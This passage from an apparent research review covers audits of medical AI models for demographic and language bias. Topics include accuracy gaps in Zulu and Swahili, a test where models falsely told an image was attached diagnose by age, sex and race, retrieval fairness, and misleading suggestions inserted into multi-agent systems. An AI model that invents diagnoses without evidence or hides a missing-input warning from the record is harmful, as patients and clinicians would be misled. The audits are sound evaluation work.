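| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The averages combine models that differ widely. The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. The gap was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 14 to 21 points for the three specialised medical models. A clinic that chose a small medical model to run on its own computers might therefore serve Zulu speakers much worse than a clinic that paid for a general model.

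Written answers had similar problems. When ten models answered open-ended questions, an automated judge rated 10.3% of the English answers and 59.7% of the Zulu answers below 3 out of 5. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring about the same in both groups of languages.

Translation quality also affects such results. Replacing machine translations with the experts' versions shifted measured accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points, up or down depending on the dataset. A small accuracy gap between languages in a machine-translated test could therefore come from the translation.

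*HealMed* reports its results by language and not by patient, but a performance gap between languages can also produce one between age groups. If grandparents in a community ask their questions in Zulu and their grandchildren ask in English, a model that is weak in Zulu will give the older people worse advice.

### Diagnoses without an image

Some models read images as well as text, and an image can fail to reach the model. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested how models respond when this happens. The prompt gave the patient's age, sex and race and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a photo of a mole. It also included a false statement that the image was attached. The model could leave the diagnosis blank.

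This design avoids the main difficulty with age probes. The correct response is the same for every patient, because there is nothing to diagnose.

The table shows the most common diagnosis for white patients and its share of 100 answers.

| Patient | GPT-5.4, brain scan | Claude Opus 4.7, mole |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 32 | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Harmless mole, 3% |
| Woman, 32 | Multiple sclerosis, 72% | None |
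| Man, 65 | Glioma, 63% | Melanoma, 94% |
| Woman, 65 | Meningioma, 58% | Melanoma, 5% |

For GPT-5.4, age changed the diagnosis for both sexes, while sex mattered mainly at 65. At that age, the model usually diagnosed the man with a glioma, which is often malignant, and the woman with a meningioma, which is usually benign. The third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely gave any diagnosis.

Vohra measured these shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have nothing in common. With $P$ for the answers when the prompt gives no patient details, $Q$ for the answers when it does, and $M$ for the average of the two:

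$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Without patient details, Claude declined to diagnose the mole every time. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it declined 6% of the time and named melanoma 94% of the time, a shift that scores 0.83. Rewording that prompt without changing the patient moved the score by at most 0.08, far less than adding the patient details did.

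But when Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined in all 100 answers. The 89-point difference between men and women depended on that one noun, and an auditor who wrote "lesion" would have found no gender difference in that case. GPT-5.4 kept its usual diagnosis after the same change.

In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the diagnosis field contained "melanoma" even though the explanation included a note that the image was missing. Someone reading the explanation would notice the problem, but software that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would leave out the note.

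The diagnoses roughly follow how common each disease is in each group, and Vohra doesn't claim to separate accurate statistics from stereotypes. Either way, a patient whose scan went missing could receive a diagnosis based mostly on age, sex and race.

Models may also rely on text when the image is present. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the text got 55.3% right, more than two systems that also had the images. Four other systems did not change about half of their correct answers when the researchers substituted an X-ray for which the opposite answer was true. If a system depends that little on the X-ray, details in the text such as the patient's age may influence its answers more than users expect.

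### Retrieved documents and several steps

Many medical tools search a library for relevant passages and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A patient's gender can then affect the answer in two ways, because the word "woman" in the question can change which passages the search finds and how the model uses them.

*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* (2025) tested retrieval with GPT-4o mini on 300 gender pairs and 300 ethnicity pairs from DiversityMedQA. Searching either textbooks or a clinical reference work raised the model's accuracy from about 70% to the low or mid 70s, with no significant difference between groups.

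That is mildly reassuring, but the test was weak. It compared the groups as though each had been tested on different questions. With 300 questions per group and 70% accuracy, such a test reliably detects only gaps of about ten percentage points or more. The audit also measured only the final answers, so it can't show whether the search returned different passages for men and women.

Other systems divide a case among several models that discuss it, so one early mistake can influence every later step. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) inserted misleading suggestions at a vulnerable point in 50 MedQA scenarios. The system's first-choice diagnosis was right in 50% of scenarios without a suggestion, 44% with the most harmful kind and 52% with another. The six-point drop amounts to only three scenarios, so these results are compatible with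 no effect.

### Combinations without a test

The table shows whether these studies reported results for different patients.

| Kind of change | By gender | By age |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, typing and layout | Yes, but for different patients | No |
| Misleading suggestion | No | No |
| Stigmatising note | Varied, but not reported alongside the wording | Varied, but not reported alongside the wording |
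| Question in another language | No | No |
| Missing image | Yes | Yes, at 32 and 65 |
| Retrieved documents | Yes | No |
| Suggestion to several cooperating models | No | No |

None of these studies reports whether the same doubting sentence does more harm when the patient in a note is a woman rather than a man, or 80 rather than 40, with the rest of the note unchanged. None adds typing errors to a message and then changes only the writer's age. The misleading suggestions don't include those doctors might make about particular groups, such as anxiety for a young woman or "just old age" for a man of 85.

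They also don't include variant pairs in Swahili or Zulu. An auditor couldn't simply translate the English edits, because neither language has separate words for "he" and "she", so the patient's gender would have to come from a noun or a name.

The retrieval test never varied the patient's age, although many guidelines apply only to certain ages and a search could return the wrong one. Bellibatlu and colleagues' tool could follow one patient from triage to prescription in systems that act over several steps, but their list of acceptable differences leaves out age. It is therefore unknown whether a slightly lower urgency rating for an older patient at the first step leads to fewer tests at the second and a missed diagnosis at the third.
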